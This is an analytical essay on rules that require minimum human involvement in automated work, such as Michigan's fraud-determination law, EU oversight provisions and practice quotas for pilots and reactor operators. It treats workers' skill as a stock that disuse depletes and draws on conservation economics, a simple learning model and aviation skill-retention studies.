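# Mandated Minimum Human Involvement as a Way to Preserve Oversight Capacity

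## What minimum-involvement rules are and what they are asked to protect

A minimum-involvement rule requires a person to do at least some part of a task that a machine could do alone. Governments and professional regulators have written such rules, or similar guidance, for welfare offices, nuclear power stations, breast-cancer screening and aviation, and the European Union has written them for automated decisions in general. Some rules set a minimum number of cases or hours. Others give people affected by a decision the right to have a human make or review it.

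Lawmakers usually defend these requirements as protection against the mistakes machines make today. The requirements may also preserve oversight capacity over time. Oversight capacity is the ability of a person, organisation or society to notice when an automated system is wrong and to correct it or do the work instead. People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and if everyone who could once do the work has stopped, nobody is well placed to notice that the machine has gone wrong.

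### A fraud finding in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the unemployment agency of the US state of Michigan let a computer program find people guilty of benefit fraud and penalise them. The program sent automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked, and if no answer came, it began taking money from tax refunds and wages, as the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). The agency then switched to having trained staff review every potential fraud case, and it later confirmed the change in a court settlement, described in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

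In December 2016 the state legislature passed a bill requiring a human to make the decision. Under section 62 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the agency may not find that someone lied to obtain benefits "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must first "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The bill passed 108 to 0 in the House and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016).

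*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports a staff review of 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. Staff reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which the program had opened the case and then passed it to an investigator. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure what a human reviewer adds. A 44 percent reversal rate is also a poor result for cases that an investigator had handled. Still, in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The statute now requires a person to decide the question of intent.

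The program might flag a claim because the wages an employer reported for a quarter seem to overlap with weeks of unemployment. Under that rule, an officer then opens the file, reads the correspondence and decides whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. This gives the claimant a chance that somebody will recognise an honest mistake, and it makes an official answerable for the finding.

The subsection that requires the officer's decision does not ensure that she keeps the ability to make it well. It sets no number of cases for her to decide and requires no training or test of her judgment. If the program also chooses which files reach her, she gets plenty of practice at rejecting bad accusations but none at finding fraud that the program missed.

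### People in the loop and on the loop

The Michigan officer is a human in the loop, a person who must act before an automated output takes effect. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and steps in only when something seems to have gone wrong. When nobody reviews the process, people are off the loop, or out of it. Usage varies, and Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop". They deliberately do not require that the person be any good at it, so someone who approves every output without reading it still counts.

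Arrangements with the same label can also differ greatly in how much of the task the person does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements by the influence human input has on the result, using a car route planner as an example. If the planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or refuse it, the paper calls this trivial monitoring. If the driver picks from several routes, that is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the planner and the driver exchange questions and answers until they reach a plan, which may be to take the train instead. The paper addresses safety and legal responsibility, but the distinction also matters for skill, because a driver who can only accept or refuse a route gets very little practice at planning one.

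People in either position are commonly prone to automation bias and skill decay. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine missed. Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice, and is called deskilling when automation took the practice away. An expert can show automation bias on her first day with a new system, while her skills are still intact. Warning her about the bias may help, but a warning can't restore skills that someone has lost.

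Skill is not enough by itself either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases of failed oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, advisers at Polish job centres had the formal power to override a program that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers forbade them to do so.

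### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument about automation and skill comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who drew her examples from industrial plants and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. That leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

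Taking over requires skill that operators keep only by using it. Bainbridge cited studies that found that an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. She argued that an operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. The operator will also have to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

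She thought the same was true of diagnosis. People recall knowledge readily if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is a weak substitute. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand, so she worried that their successors would not have the same skills.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Many approval forms can be filled in just as inattentively. A deeper problem arises when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", because the person cannot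 check its decisions step by step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A modern benefits office can have the same division of labour. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo on the main US food-aid programme, describes software in Illinois that processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and passes it to a caseworker if it is incomplete or shows a change. This need not erode caseworkers' skills, because households' circumstances change often enough that caseworkers should still get a steady supply of real work. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain experience as part of the job. Skills are at risk when the automation rarely needs human help. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

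She suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers found that laughable, by giving them time on a simulator. This is close to what later became the practice quota, a minimum-involvement rule with a numerical requirement.

But she thought automatic systems should handle some situations. She wrote that a process should shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple. In her view, a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

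The paper is short and rests on reasoning and a handful of industrial studies. Its best-supported part concerns the physical control of a running process, which is not part of a fraud investigator's job. Only the claim about knowledge and recall carries over to her, and it is plausible but needs evidence from work like hers.

### What a required person is for

Policymakers often add a person to an automated process expecting the pair to combine the strengths of humans and machines. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". They argue that the pair has problems of its own, such as bungled handovers between machine and human. Bainbridge's paper suggests a further problem, which is that what people do better than machines depends on what they have practiced recently.

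Lawmakers should know what a human is there to do before they require one. Crootof and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of nine possible roles. The most obvious is correcting errors, which includes adapting a sound general recommendation to an unusual case. For example, a program that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that blood transfusions are available, while the doctor knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. A person can also give reasons for a decision, so that the people it affects can accept or contest it. Some people hold that letting a machine make an important decision about a person is an affront to dignity, however good the decision is.

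Other roles have less to do with the quality of the outcome. Someone may be there to carry responsibility, either because she makes the final decision or because the organisation wants somebody to blame. A human can also usefully slow a process down. For example, a rule that a human must approve each trade would remove much of the advantage of high-frequency trading. The remaining roles are to preserve jobs, to act as a backstop when the system breaks down, to show that something has been done about automation, and to help users deal with the machine.

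The power and information a person needs depend on why they are involved. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it but, on this account, does not need the power to change it, and someone who is there to absorb blame only needs to be present.

Preserving competence is not on the list. The backstop role, which the paper calls "resilience", comes nearest, and the paper also lists "skill fade" among the known problems of mixed systems. But a person who steps in on the day of a failure must have kept up their competence beforehand. That takes repeated practice at the task itself, with feedback, and at least some of it must be done without the machine's help. None of the other purposes needs this practice in the same way, though error correction will in time suffer without it.

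Food aid in Georgia shows how a requirement for human involvement can keep officials accountable without keeping them in practice. By law, civil servants must conduct the interviews and make the final decisions on eligibility. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, Georgia uses software to fill in certain renewal applications, compare them with the information already on record and flag mismatches. A civil servant then reviews the case and certifies the household. A named official remains responsible for every decision, but in those cases the official no longer does the comparing, which is how people learn to sense that something in a file is off. Georgia uses the software only for applicants who have sent in all their documents electronically, so its staff presumably still handle other renewals from start to finish. If so, they stay in practice because of the software's limits,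 and the requirement that a civil servant decide would not stop the state from automating the preparation of those renewals too.

Supporters of the civil-servant requirement do cite competence. *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, from the anti-hunger group FRAC, points to these employees' extensive training and deep knowledge. That is a good reason to want them in the job, but the legal test is who employs the person, so an official can still pass it after losing that knowledge. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions tend to present the defence of their jobs as a concern for accuracy. Arguments from competence deserve the same suspicion, which can be addressed by asking whether anyone measures the competence.

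A measure can also preserve skill without giving the people affected a human decision. For example, an hour on a simulator may keep an operator's skill fresh, but it involves no real claimant or patient.

### Four forms of rule

Minimum-involvement rules differ most in what they require. The table lists the four main forms and, for each, one way someone could comply and still lose the skill.

| What the rule fixes | Typical example | How compliance and competence can part |
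|---|---|---|
| An amount of practice | Shifts per quarter for reactor operators, cases per two years for mammogram readers | The practice is routine, or the automated aid is on throughout |
| An encouragement to practise | Guidance to airlines on manual flying | Pilots and airlines find little occasion to follow it |
| A right to a human decision | The limit in EU data protection law (the GDPR) on decisions made solely by machine | A person handles only the contested cases, or approves what the machine proposes |
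| A duty to make oversight effective | The human-oversight article of the EU AI Act | Staff learn to supervise the system and never work without it |

European law has several terms for human involvement. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) distinguishes among "oversight" in the AI Act, "intervention" in the GDPR and "review" in the Digital Services Act. Review requires suitably qualified staff to take part in handling a user's complaint about content moderation. Intervention and review both give an individual access to a person, though review does so only after the automated decision has taken effect. Oversight is a duty attached to the system, whether or not anyone complains. Unlike a practice quota, none of the three specifies how much work the human must do.

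Reading any of these laws as a conservation rule is an interpretation. A conservation rule limits use or requires upkeep now so that a stock does not fall below a chosen level, as catch limits do in a fishery. Oversight capacity can be seen as a stock that shrinks with disuse, but few of these laws state that preserving it is their aim. Michigan's legislators were responding to false accusations. The draft AI Act, as Crootof and colleagues quote it, justified human oversight by present risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

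One official text, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), comes closer, with the item "Periodically test operator decision-making without ADM support". This tests unassisted competence, meaning how well a person does the task without the automated aid. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and it lists the item under a heading about blind trust in automation, so the stated concern is still automation bias rather than skill decay. But the test would serve both purposes. If the Michigan officer overturned no flags for a year, nobody could tell from her record whether the program had made no mistakes or she could no longer spot them. Having her review a few dozen files without the program would help show which was true.

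## Oversight capacity as a stock that disuse runs down

Testing an officer without the program would show how well she judges files today. An agency that wants to keep that ability also needs to know how many of her colleagues could pass the same test and where their successors will come from. Oversight capacity can run low at any one of these three levels while the others still seem adequate.

For one person, the stock is her ability to do the work unassisted, which declines when she stops practising. For an organisation, it is the pool of competent people, which also changes as staff join, resign and retire. A fraud unit whose only good investigator retires loses her skills even if they never declined. For a society, the stock is the supply of people who can teach the work and of recruits who want to learn it. An agency that has lost all its investigators can hire new ones only while some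 other employer still trains them.

Damage to the supply of future supervisors takes years to show. Organisations are likely to hand routine tasks to AI agents first, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that junior staff need experience with such tasks to develop judgment. Today's senior staff can go on supervising the agents, but fewer people will be ready to replace them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also notes that people who use an agent for an unfamiliar task may not develop the basic skills needed to take over from it.

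*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 essay published by the World Economic Forum that gives its author's view and not the Forum's, makes much the same argument as Bainbridge, but about AI oversight in general. It argues that a better system can weaken oversight by taking over the work that kept overseers in practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the feel for what a draft has left out. The essay recommends that employers require structured practice without the system, because good intentions are not enough. It also asserts that in many cases the overseer could no longer do the job unaided, but offers no measurements to support this.

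The essay's claim that capability and oversight risk rise together is too strong. A better system reduces the lawyer's practice only if her firm gives it more of the work. The system also makes fewer mistakes, so her clients may be better off even as she gets worse at checking. The danger is greatest where mistakes are very harmful but too rare to give people much practice at catching them.

### A fishery in reverse

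A fishery is the standard example of a stock that present behaviour can run down. The stock holds steady if boats catch as many fish as breeding adds. If they catch more, fewer fish are left to breed, and the next year's growth may shrink too.

Skill differs from a fish stock in that disuse, rather than use, depletes it. An investigator who decides a hundred files without the program will probably be better at it afterwards. The counterpart of a catch limit is therefore a cap on how much work people may delegate to the program. Such a cap also sets a minimum for human work, since an agency that may delegate at most 60 percent of its files must have its staff do at least 40 percent themselves.

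Oversight capacity differs from fish stocks in other ways. Fish stocks often recover if boats stay in port, but oversight capacity shrinks further if a training programme closes for five years. The burden also falls on different people. A catch limit reduces fishing crews' income, while a minimum level of human work may mean slower or worse decisions for the claimants and patients whose cases provide the practice, and the people who benefit may be other claimants years later.

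Skill has been treated as a resource since at least 1951, when Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, listed people's labour, skill and talent as resources alongside soil and water in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (Ciriacy-Wantrup, 1951), a pamphlet for Californian farmers. He defined conservation as shifting the use of resources towards the future, and depletion as shifting it towards the present. A farmer can conserve by using less now, or by putting in money or effort now without using any less. Practice requirements conserve skill in the second way. He also warned that conservation can be wasteful, since beyond some point it uses up more of other resources than it saves.

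### The safe minimum standard of conservation

The pamphlet described resources with a "danger zone". Once such a resource falls into this zone, people can restore it only at great cost or not at all. For example, nobody could bring back the passenger pigeon once its breeding stock was gone. In his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*, Ciriacy-Wantrup turned this observation into a policy rule, the safe minimum standard of conservation, which is to keep the stock out of the danger zone. The book calls this the critical zone.

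Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, describe a threshold below which restoring a resource would cost more than it is worth. Because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, they treat the critical zone as a range above it, with the standard at the top of that range. Ciriacy-Wantrup was mainly concerned with economic irreversibility, which can set in while recovery is still physically possible. Where it sets in depends on technology, people's wants and their institutions. The loss of a skill is usually irreversible in this economic sense. A society could probably rebuild a forgotten craft from manuals and recordings, but it would have to pay for years of trial and error.

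Thresholds matter because they change what a regulator can safely do. If a decline is easy to reverse, she can let automation proceed, watch the results and require more human work later if necessary. If there is a threshold, she may find out where it is only after crossing it. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought nobody could reliably estimate the probability of such losses, so he did not want to set the standard by weighing expected benefits against costs. He instead used economic calculation to find the cheapest way of meeting it.

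He also advised against stating the standard as a quantity, because conditions vary so much that it is generally more practical to prescribe conservation practices, such as how farmers should plough a slope. This is a good argument for practice quotas, since a regulator can count an operator's shifts much more easily than measure the diagnostic ability of a whole profession. But a farmer can follow the ploughing rule and still lose soil, and a doctor can read the required number of scans with the automated aid switched on, so someone has to check the soil or the skill from time to time.

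Later economists disagreed about how binding the standard should be. Richard Bishop proposed in 1978 that society should keep to it unless the social costs are unacceptably large. Bishop and Scott's *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* (1999) defends this version on three premises: the loss could be very large and irreversible, nobody knows whether it will be, and fairness to later generations matters. Bishop and Scott report that most environmental economists ignore the standard, partly because they doubt the losses would be so large. One estimate they cite valued an additional species for drug research at about $33,000, too little to pay for much protection.

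The same doubt applies to human skill. The premises fit nuclear reactor operators better than they fit people who transcribe dictation. If transcribers lost their skill, customers would suffer some inconvenience, and new transcribers could learn the work fairly quickly.

### A small model of the stock

A small model helps to show how much human work a floor might have to require. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let S be competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let h be the unassisted share, the fraction of cases that people do without the automated aid. Then:

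dS/dt = a·h·(1 − S) − d·S

The left side is the rate at which competence changes. On the right, a·h·(1 − S) is learning, which increases with practice and slows as people approach the top of the scale, and d·S is skill decay. Competence settles where the two balance, at S* = a·h/(a·h + d).

Suppose that a is 1 and d is 0.2 per year, so that someone who stopped practising would lose about 18 percent of her remaining skill in a year. If people do all the work themselves, competence settles at 0.83. It settles at 0.71 if they do half of it and at 0.33 if they do a tenth. A regulator who wants to hold competence at 0.7 would need people to do about 47 percent of the work unassisted.

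In this version, automating the first half of the work reduces competence only slightly, and most of the loss comes from automating the rest. An agency that automates half its cases and sees hardly any decline might wrongly conclude that it can safely automate the others. If the agency cuts the unassisted share from 1 to 0.1 overnight, the savings begin at once, but competence takes about a year to fall below 0.7. Going back to doing all the work unassisted would restore competence to 0.7 in a little over a year, while going back to doing half would take almost five years.

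The equation assumes that people can always learn from practice, whoever is around to teach them. For many jobs it is more realistic to assume that learning also depends on competent colleagues. Multiplying the learning term by S gives:

dS/dt = a·h·S·(1 − S) − d·S

Competence now settles at 1 − d/(a·h) if that is above zero, and otherwise dies out. The table compares the two versions.

| Unassisted share | Long-run competence if practice is enough | Long-run competence if learning also needs competent teachers |
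|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the model includes teachers, people must do about 67 percent of the work unassisted to hold competence at 0.7. If they do 20 percent or less unassisted, competence eventually falls to zero, so a 10 percent floor would only delay the loss.

This threshold is an amount of practice. While any skill remains, raising the unassisted share above 0.2 will slowly rebuild it. From a competence of 0.01, a society that did half the work unassisted would need about 14 years to get back to 0.3. Few governments would wait that long, so the loss is close to what Ciriacy-Wantrup meant by economic irreversibility.

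A true point of no return can appear when people choose how much to delegate. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar learning equation but lets delegation grow whenever the AI is more capable than the person, and faster when other people delegate too. The model has two stable outcomes: either people do the work and keep their skill, or they delegate everything and lose nearly all of it. In the simulations, human capability stayed above 0.80 while the AI's capability was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.16 when the AI's reached 0.90. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more capability than the baseline simulation, in which the AI already failed 5 percent of the time.

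The evidence for those numbers is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from a single observed decline in each of four fields, and they acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so the fit cannot test the model. For airline pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of skill. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, although much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. The 20 percent requirement that does well in their simulation leads to zero in the illustration above. The floor needed depends on how fast people gain and lose the particular skill, so those rates have to be measured for each job.

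Both versions of the illustration leave out the spacing of cases, their difficulty, and feedback, all of which affect how much people learn from each case. Forty cases in one week in January count the same as forty spread over the year. A hundred routine files may teach an investigator nothing about an unusual fraud, and a person who never finds out whether she was right may gain confidence without improving. Investigators could therefore fully meet a quota that fixes only the number of cases while their competence fell.

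The model also leaves out how practice is divided among staff. Suppose an organisation can do only 20 percent of its cases unassisted, and practice alone is enough for learning. If it spreads those cases evenly, everyone's competence settles at 0.5, whereas giving them all to a fifth of the staff keeps that group at 0.83 while the others lose their skill. If catching the machine's errors requires a competence of 0.7, nobody can do it under the even spread. A small group in full practice may therefore be more useful than a light quota for everyone, provided its members see the cases where errors occur.

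### Why employers may let the stock fall

Keeping people in practice costs an employer money now, because the machine would do some of their cases faster or better. The return comes later, and the trained people may have left by then. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms will not pay for general training, which teaches skills that workers can take to another employer. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of an investment bank training analysts whom a rival could then hire.

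Becker expected trainees to pay for their own training by accepting lower wages while they learned. In many professions, they have paid by doing dull work for less than it was worth. A law firm, for example, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which helped it recover the cost of training her. If AI does the contract review, her work covers less of that cost.

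Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), model this bargain. AI takes over the simplest tasks, which reduces what a beginner can offer, but it may also make fully trained people more productive, which increases the gains from training. In Abraham Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo describes the result as a race between the two effects. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if such a novice produces work worth $100,000 a year, a fully trained colleague would have to produce work worth more than about $272,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

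Skill can also decline without any loss of junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, by working beside an expert, and who end up as skilled as that expert. They cannot borrow against their future earnings and wages cannot fall below zero, so they can offer only their labour in return. Suppose a leading litigator who needed four juniors now needs two. The other two find work with a weaker lawyer, learn less, and later have less to teach. Total employment has not changed, but half as many juniors now learn the leading litigator's methods.

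In Ide's model, automation can also leave the litigator with more juniors than before, if it saves her so much time that she takes on many more cases. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, because junior workers have fared worse than senior ones in the occupations most exposed to it. But he notes that testing his mechanism would require information on displaced juniors' next jobs, which the data do not yet include.

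Employers have some reason to keep their people in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers perform worse than its AI but must take over when the AI fails. The firm gives them some of the work anyway so that they can serve as a fallback. The share it gives them can be largest when the AI is moderately reliable, since an AI that fails constantly is hardly worth using and one that never fails needs no fallback. A firm can therefore have sound commercial reasons to give its workers less of the work as failures become rare, which is also when they get the least practice from real failures.

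Workers' freedom to change jobs can lower or raise a firm's investment in their skills. Singh and colleagues find that mobility reduces this investment if workers respond only weakly to the chance to build skills, as Becker's argument suggests. If they respond strongly, a firm that cannot compete on pay may offer more hands-on work to attract them. But it then tends to favour people who are already skilled, whereas a firm that only wants a fallback invests most in the least skilled. Competition for talent may therefore maintain the skills of a few experts while doing little for beginners.

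### Commons, public good or training externality

Oversight capacity may not be a commons, though the label is tempting. A commons is a resource that is hard to keep people away from and that each user diminishes for the others, such as fish in the open sea. A public good, such as a storm warning, is also open to everyone, but one person's use leaves no less for others. A training externality is narrower and arises when an employer trains someone and others get part of the benefit without paying.

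One person's competence is neither a commons nor a public good, because she can work for only one employer at a time and can refuse to work for any of them. If she changes jobs, her new employer may benefit from training the old one paid for, an ordinary training externality. A profession's pool of trained people looks more like a commons, since every hospital can recruit from it and a radiologist hired by one is unavailable to the others, but hospitals have to pay her, and hiring her does not destroy her skill. The pool shrinks because too few employers add to it.

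The ability to discover that a widely used system is wrong comes closest to a public good. If a few skilled radiologists find that a popular program misses a certain kind of tumour and publish the finding, every hospital that uses the program benefits, including those with no radiologist who could have noticed. Each hospital therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community's general knowledge as a public good that goes out of date unless people renew it. A good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. People who study a problem learn about both, and the general part of what they learn adds to the community's knowledge. When AI supplies advice about their particular situation,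 people study less and add less general knowledge, which they still need to use the advice well. If people cut back their studying sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, the community's general knowledge eventually falls to zero.

The proposed remedy is to limit the AI's accuracy. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that issued the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap. A minimum-involvement rule would instead require human effort and leave the AI's accuracy unchanged. The summary offers some theoretical support for this approach. According to the summary, AI erodes collective knowledge but does not eliminate it where people keep learning regardless, as in professions with mandatory training. Such training helps only if it involves real effort.

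Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that collapse in the model depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which the original paper does not estimate. They add that people might use the time they save to work on harder problems and so produce new general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people to teach younger ones. The criticism is fair, but Ide's model includes older teachers, and skills can still spread more slowly in it.

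Another objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in that case, some knowledge survives even without human effort. But oversight also depends on who holds the knowledge. People who rely on an AI system to explain a field to them are poorly placed to notice when its explanations are wrong.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an externality that involves no public good. Workers learn from the tasks they do, and each firm is too small to take account of how its automation affects what workers across the industry learn. In economies where people can learn a lot on the job, this can lead to either limited automation with plenty of learning or much more automation with little or no learning. Workers are worse off in the second outcome, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms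 would see little sign in their accounts that the economy had ended up in the worse one.

Afrouzi and colleagues observe that Garicano and Rayo's model contains no externality. The expert and the apprentice may simply find that their arrangement is no longer worthwhile.

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If juniors' inability to pay for training is the only problem, loans or subsidised apprenticeships would deal with it without reserving work for humans. Afrouzi and colleagues favour taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. They warn that a blanket tax on the technology could backfire by also discouraging uses that give people more to learn from. A poorly targeted minimum for human work could also discourage those uses. The case for a minimum is strongest for preserving the ability to catch errors that affect everyone,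 because no single employer earns the full return on preserving it.

"Commons" is therefore a loose description of most of this. Vaughn (1997) reports in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* that Ciriacy-Wantrup complained that the "catchy phrase" about the tragedy of the commons had caused much confusion. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought common property was no more tragic than private property, and that everything depended on the institutions governing its use. He and Bishop pointed to fishing quotas as one arrangement that could work.

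### Software, a field without a floor

Programming shows how quickly people can hand over a task when no rule requires them to keep doing some of it. According to Singh and colleagues, AI generates about three-quarters of the new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. Programmers generally have no equivalent of the shifts that reactor operators are required to work.

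That does not mean that Google's unassisted share is 25 percent. Engineers may use AI for some of the code they still write, which would make the true share lower. But an engineer who specifies a program, reads the result and tracks down a fault is practising much of what overseeing code requires. It is less clear whether people who rarely write code can become good at reading it, or stay good at it. One experiment that Singh and colleagues cite gives some cause for concern, since programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library ended up worse at reading and debugging code on their own.

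The stock of shared knowledge may be shrinking too. On Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Strangers who run into the same bug later can use an answer posted there, but usually not one given in a private chat. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may have moved their discussions to internal wikis and other places researchers cannot see. If so, the knowledge still exists, but outsiders and newcomers have less access to it.

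Software companies could set their own minimums for human involvement, as some employers in other fields have. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, and some institutions make people handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. But an employer can drop such a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, and would save money immediately.

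## What studies show about losing and keeping unassisted skill

Since at least 1971, aviation researchers have studied how fast people lose a skill and how much practice they need to keep it. Airline pilots now spend much of a flight supervising equipment that does what they first learned to do themselves. Studies of doctors and students who use AI are much newer, and their results conflict.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in the cockpit

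Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which keeps track of a route that the pilots enter before departure. They flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

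The pilots could still fly by hand. In the hardest condition, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), they strayed during the arrival from the assigned course in 1 of 48 assignments (2 percent), the assigned speed in 7 (15 percent) and the assigned altitude in 5 (10 percent). With the autopilot on, they made no course errors, 4 speed errors and 1 altitude error. The differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions. These are still good results for people who seldom practised. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever flew with both aids off to keep their skills sharp.

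The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune the beacon and 15 could fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

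The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults, then gave the pilots false readings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not deal with it, and oversight capacity includes both. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of all the pilots set it off four times or more.

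Some pilots did better than others, and attention may be part of the reason. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when it did not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the skill. But the same correlations would also appear if some pilots were less attentive than others with or without automation, and 16 volunteers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

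The study also lacks a test from before these pilots relied on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The only evidence that they had once been good at navigating by beacon is that all 16 said they had had considerable training in it. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer partly fills this gap. Casner and colleagues report that it trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their recall of procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. Because the two studies have different weaknesses but find the same pattern, the pattern is more credible than it would be from either study alone.

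### Recent practice and long experience

Manual skills do decline without practice, though the decline may be too small to show up in a count of large errors. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots a difficult manual flying task and had an examiner grade them. A significant proportion flew poorly. The pilots' performance depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on how much they had done so over their careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they controlled airspeed, and other researchers have named poor airspeed control as a cause of many accidents involving poor manual flying.

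*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of pilots from one airline. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Near the end of a simulated night flight, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to land by hand without a flight director. Seven of the captains (25.9 percent) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the first officers (6.7 percent), even though the captains had more than four times as many flying hours.

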